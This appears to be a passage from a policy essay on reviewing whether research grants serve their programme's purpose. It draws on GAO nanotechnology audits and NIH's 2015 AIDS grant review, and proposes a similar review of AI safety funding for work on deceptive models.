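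NSF officials told GAO that part of the problem was that they had reported projects with "some relevance" to risk, although the definition required risk to be the main purpose. Other projects were harder to classify. In some studies of drugs that used nanotechnology, GAO could not tell how much of the research concerned the drugs' safety and how much concerned their effectiveness. The government's written instructions to agencies did not cover how to classify such projects.

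Spending clearly directed at risk research still rose between the two audits, from $30.5 million to $76.0 million by GAO's counts. The extra agencies and the changed definition may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it, because the figures for NIH and the Environmental Protection Agency alone rose by about $34 million.

After its 2012 audit, GAO also recommended setting performance measures and estimating what the necessary research would cost. It closed both recommendations as not implemented after an official told it in 2016 that the Initiative had done neither.

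### A stricter count of the same year

Andrew Maynard co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology risks before becoming chief science adviser to a nanotechnology project at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. In his testimony to a House committee, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008) estimated that the US spent $13 million on "highly relevant" risk research in 2006. He said the Initiative had claimed five times as much for research related to risk, which would be about $65 million. His estimate was less than half of what GAO accepted for the same year.

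These figures are compatible, because a project can be related to risk without being mainly about it, and a project mainly about risk may not answer an urgent question. GAO's analysis helps explain the gap. A government working group had ranked the research needs of regulators and others. Of the 25 projects on nanomaterials in the environment that GAO accepted, three addressed the need ranked first and 11 the one ranked fourth.

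Maynard had a reason to prefer a low number, because he was asking Congress to reserve at least 10% of the nanotechnology research budget for work on risks. But he also made the information behind his assessment public, so others could check whether he had been too harsh. An alignment funder could report its own spending at all three levels: projects that mention deceptive models, projects mainly about them, and projects that address a question the funder had named as urgent.

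### How NIH sorted its AIDS grants

NIH went further than GAO could because it controlled the money. In August 2015 its director said that AIDS funds should go to research that would "help end the AIDS pandemic in the shortest timeframe possible", according to NIH. The agency published matching priorities, based partly on its advisory council's report. The following month Eisinger, then running the Office of AIDS Research, set out a plan to apply them to existing awards.

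The office and a small panel of scientific staff from NIH's institutes would examine every AIDS-funded grant, contract and in-house project due for renewal in fiscal 2016. They would judge only whether each project should receive AIDS money, not its scientific merit. Low-priority projects would lose that money at renewal, and it would go into a common pool for more relevant work.

The table below summarises the criteria, with an invented equivalent for a fund that supports research on deceptive language models.

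| Priority | NIH's criteria | Invented AI safety equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| High | Vaccines and prevention, better treatments, research towards a cure, illnesses that accompany HIV, and the basic science, training and work on health disparities behind them | Tests a way to detect or prevent deception |
| Medium | HIV is a meaningful part of the project, for example because people with HIV are one group in a larger study, or the results include tools useful to HIV researchers | Measures several kinds of model failure, including deception |
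| Low | The project has no focus on HIV, or HIV is one of many outcomes and the team doesn't study what is distinctive about it | Makes models more accurate and mentions deception as a possible application |

These criteria improve on a yes-or-no test because they give reviewers a category for borderline cases. But the medium group is very broad. Many laboratory techniques could be useful to HIV researchers, and the equivalent rule in AI safety would admit almost any tool for studying neural networks. The Alignment Project's award for simulated physics data would probably count as medium.

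The reviewers were only partly independent. The AIDS office did not choose individual grants, but some panel members came from the institutes that did. Institute staff had a reason to protect their colleagues' projects. The AIDS office may have had the opposite incentive, since every project marked low freed money for the priorities it was promoting. A panel with both groups may have been fairer than either group alone, but an outside reviewer would have had neither incentive.

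### What the AIDS review found

The results came out at a meeting of the NIH director's advisers in December 2015. Science reported that 242 of 832 outside grants were low priority, accounting for $65 million, or 16% of the funding under review. Among NIH's in-house projects, 26 of 56 were low priority, and those 26 were worth $6.6 million. Outside applicants overstating their proposals' relevance can't explain the low-priority projects in NIH's own laboratories.

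The report in Science gives the share of low-priority grants as "about 20%", but 242 is 29% of 832. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong or they describe different sets of grants. The 16% share of funding is consistent with either percentage, because low-priority grants could have been smaller on average. If every figure except the 20% is right, low-priority grants averaged about $270,000 and the rest about $580,000.

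*NIH HIV/AIDS Research Agenda*, a later NIH presentation (Goodenow, 2019), charts the share of projects and of dollars that matched the agency's priorities in each year from 2016 to 2020. The lowest of the ten figures is 78.9%, so no more than about 21% of projects or money fell outside the priorities in any year. That fits "about 20%" better than 29%, although the chart may cover a different set of projects. Anyone quoting the 2015 result should give the count and the dollars, and say that the percentage is disputed.

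These figures are only a rough measure of drift. NIH applied priorities it had published in August 2015 to grants awarded years earlier, so a basic study of the immune system may have served the AIDS programme's purpose when it began but ranked low on the new list. Medium-priority projects, however, kept their AIDS money even if HIV was a fairly small part of them. The 16% is therefore the share of money that failed a new test of priority, and the share that was outside the programme's purpose from the start could be higher or lower.

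### What happened in later years

By 2019, NIH's AIDS office was reviewing the portfolio every year, according to Goodenow. When a project ended and no longer matched the priorities, its money went into a Strategic Fund for new work. The highest figure on her chart is 95.3%, and she presented the series as evidence of increased alignment. She was speaking in May 2019, so the figures for 2020 must have been projections.

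The improvement is consistent with the review working, but NIH changed several things at once. Under Eisinger's plan, the office also began to check draft funding calls, require every new or renewed project to match the priorities, and correct how institutes coded their projects. Researchers had read the priorities, and some may have learned to describe their work in those terms. The people running the programme also produced the figures. The series shows that an agency can keep up a yearly review, but it is weak evidence that the review changed the research.

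Coding can also distort individual categories. In fiscal 2018 NIH counted $176 million, about 6% of its AIDS spending, as research towards a cure. When advisory council members asked about the low figure, Goodenow replied that NIH's coding made the total look smaller than it was, according to NIH's *OARAC 50th Meeting Minutes*. A few years earlier NIH had no separate budget for cure research, according to its *Office of AIDS Research Advisory Council Forty-Third Meeting* (2016), so part of any apparent growth since then may come from the new category. An AI safety funder that adds a category for deceptive models should recode its old awards before reporting that work on deception has increased.

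The $65 million was also a small share of NIH's AIDS spending, about 2%, because only some grants were due for renewal that year. Science reported that the total moved could have exceeded $400 million if later groups of grants had contained the same proportion of low-priority work.

### Counting a project that is only partly relevant

Many projects serve more than one purpose, so a review needs a rule for dividing their funding among those purposes. NIH used a sliding scale, under which a project with 10–25% AIDS content could draw 25% of its funding from the AIDS budget, one with 26–50% could draw 50%, and so on.

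Suppose an AI safety funder used these bands to measure its on-target share, and 30% of the work on one of its $400,000 grants concerned alignment. The funder would have spent $120,000 on alignment. Under NIH's rule, the project would fall in the 26–50% band and be counted at 50%, or $200,000, which is two-thirds more than the actual amount.

| Alignment work in a $400,000 grant | True amount | Amount under NIH's bands |
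|---|---|---|
| 8% | $32,000 | $0 |
| 12% | $48,000 | $100,000 |
| 25% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 26% | $104,000 | $200,000 |
| 30% | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| 60% | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| 90% | $360,000 | $400,000 |

The overcounts don't cancel out across a portfolio, because only the lowest band rounds down. If a funder's projects were equal in size and spread evenly from wholly irrelevant to wholly relevant, the true on-target share would be 50%, but the bands would give 60%. The bands also double the amount counted when a project moves from 25% to 26%, so applicants and programme officers would have an incentive to aim for just above that line.

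NIH designed the scale to decide how much of a project the AIDS budget could pay for. Rounding up is tolerable for that purpose because it saves institutes from arguing over every percentage point. A funder that wants to measure relevance should use the middle of each band instead. For the example grant, that would be 38%, or $152,000, which is still too high but much closer. Over many projects, these errors should roughly cancel out.

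Counting each project as wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant can be worse. When GAO examined nanotechnology spending in 2012, it found that NSF and NIST counted only the relevant part of a mixed project as risk research, while NIH's rules required it to put each project entirely in one category. Under NIH's rule, the example grant would count as either $400,000 or nothing. A funder can therefore change its on-target share considerably just by changing how it counts projects.

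### What a review of AI safety awards would involve

AI safety funders have published some of the material that a relevance review would need. UK AISI has described several of the Alignment Project's 60 awards, abstracts of many NSF awards are public, and ARIA has explained why it changed Safeguarded AI. In a relevance review, a funder would also group all its awards by how well they fit a fixed purpose, report the total funding for each group, and state what it will do about the awards that don't fit.

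The Alignment Project would be a good place to try a relevance review. UK AISI already has a written test in its control and alignment questions, and it holds the full proposals and the teams' progress reports. If two outside readers each spent two hours on each of the 60 awards, the review would take 240 hours. At £100 an hour, it would cost £24,000, or less than 0.1% of the £27 million fund.

The readers should sort the awards separately and publish how often they agreed. Fewer awards are easy to sort in alignment than in nanotechnology, where an auditor with no specialist training can usually tell a water filter from a study of toxicity. Two specialists might reasonably disagree about Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser, for example. Listing such awards as "disputed", with their total funding, would be more accurate than forcing a verdict on each one.

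Reviewers should also read the proposals and check what the teams did, rather than rely on public abstracts or keyword searches, which can miss relevant work. NIH used a keyword search to compile its nanotechnology risk research, and GAO found a relevant piece of work that the search had missed because its description contained none of the search terms. A search for "alignment" would likewise miss relevant work by a cryptographer who never uses the term.

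Attaching a consequence to the review is harder. NIH could act at renewal because many of its grantees apply for more money, but the Alignment Project has no second round planned. A poor result would have to affect something else, such as the wording of the institute's next call or whether the backers contribute again. The funder should commit to a consequence before the review starts. For example, it could promise that if 30% of the money turns out to have gone to general machine learning, it will remove the clause that let those projects in.

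### Judging old awards by new standards

Reviewers know about developments that came after the awards were made. Suppose a team won money in 2025 to detect deception in a type of model that developers had abandoned by 2027. The project was relevant when the funder approved it, so it would be unfair to call it drift, but it may still be a poor candidate for more money.

A review can deal with this by judging each award separately against the purpose the funder had published when it made the award and against the funder's current priorities. The first comparison measures drift, and the second helps with renewals. NIH's published results cover only the comparison with current priorities, so they can't show how badly the original AIDS label had failed.

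Knowing how a project turned out can bias reviewers too, because a failed project may seem irrelevant. The funder could guard against this by having reviewers classify each project before they see its results.

### Researchers funded in good faith

A scientist who applied honestly may have relied on a grant to hire students and buy equipment. Some AIDS-funded researchers did not know which budget their money came from, so cancelling their grants halfway through would have punished them for how someone else had classified their work.

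NIH let existing awards run their course and withdrew AIDS money only at renewal. Low-priority projects of high merit could still compete for other NIH funds, according to VUMC's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research*, a medical centre's page that reproduces the rules. This helped, but Science noted that competition for the other money might be stiffer, and a laboratory that depended on a renewal could still have had to close. "If it's your funding, it's going to be very challenging," said Chris Beyrer, the president of the International AIDS Society, though he also reported broad support for the review.

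Waiting for renewal also costs the programme money. If a funder discovers in the first year of a four-year grant that the project doesn't address the funder's problem, it keeps paying for three more years. That expense is reasonable when the researchers are doing the work they proposed, since the funder made the mistake. It is much less reasonable when a team has quietly dropped the work it promised, and a funder can use milestones to deal with that case.

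A strict review can also hurt neighbouring fields. The activist Mark Harrington supported the changes but worried that research on infections that often accompany HIV, such as tuberculosis, might suffer. COSSA reported that the signatories of a letter complained that the new priorities played down the importance of reducing drug abuse to prevent HIV infections. The drug abuse institute's work on addiction medicines had raised the same question in the 1990s. Reviewers can't settle such disputes grant by grant, so the funder has to settle them when it writes the criteria, preferably after hearing from the people likely to lose out.

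### When politicians get the list

A relevance review lists grants that reviewers think the programme should not have funded, and a politician who dislikes the whole programme can use the list to attack it. In 2015, Senator Bill Cassidy, a critic of the AIDS budget, complained about $1 million spent over four years on a study of Chinese men who have sex with men. He said the money would have been better spent on Alzheimer's disease, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG's response to Sen. Cassidy statements on AIDS research spending*.

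Published criteria give a funder some defence against this kind of attack. Under NIH's 2015 rules, a study that includes people at elevated risk of HIV can count as at least medium priority, even if it sounds odd when described in a speech. Without written rules, the agency would have had to defend the project by whatever standard the politician chose.

Acting only at renewal is the stronger protection, because the review then gives no one new power to cancel an active grant. But this depends on other laws staying the same. If US agencies gained the power to end active grants whenever their priorities changed, as the White House budget office proposed in May 2026, officials could use a list made for renewals to cancel projects immediately. A funder worried about this could publish the totals for each group and the reasons for typical decisions, but share each project's result only with its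 researchers and an independent auditor. Outsiders would then have to rely on the auditor to confirm that the sorting was fair.

Neither protection works if the government rewrites the criteria. NIH's HIV plan of October 2026 was checked for agreement with the administration's priorities, so a future review based on it could move money for political reasons while following every published rule. A funder can make such a change visible by continuing to score its awards against the original purpose as well as the new one. If the share serving the new priorities rises while the share serving the original purpose falls, the programme has changed its aim, even if its name and budget have stayed the same.
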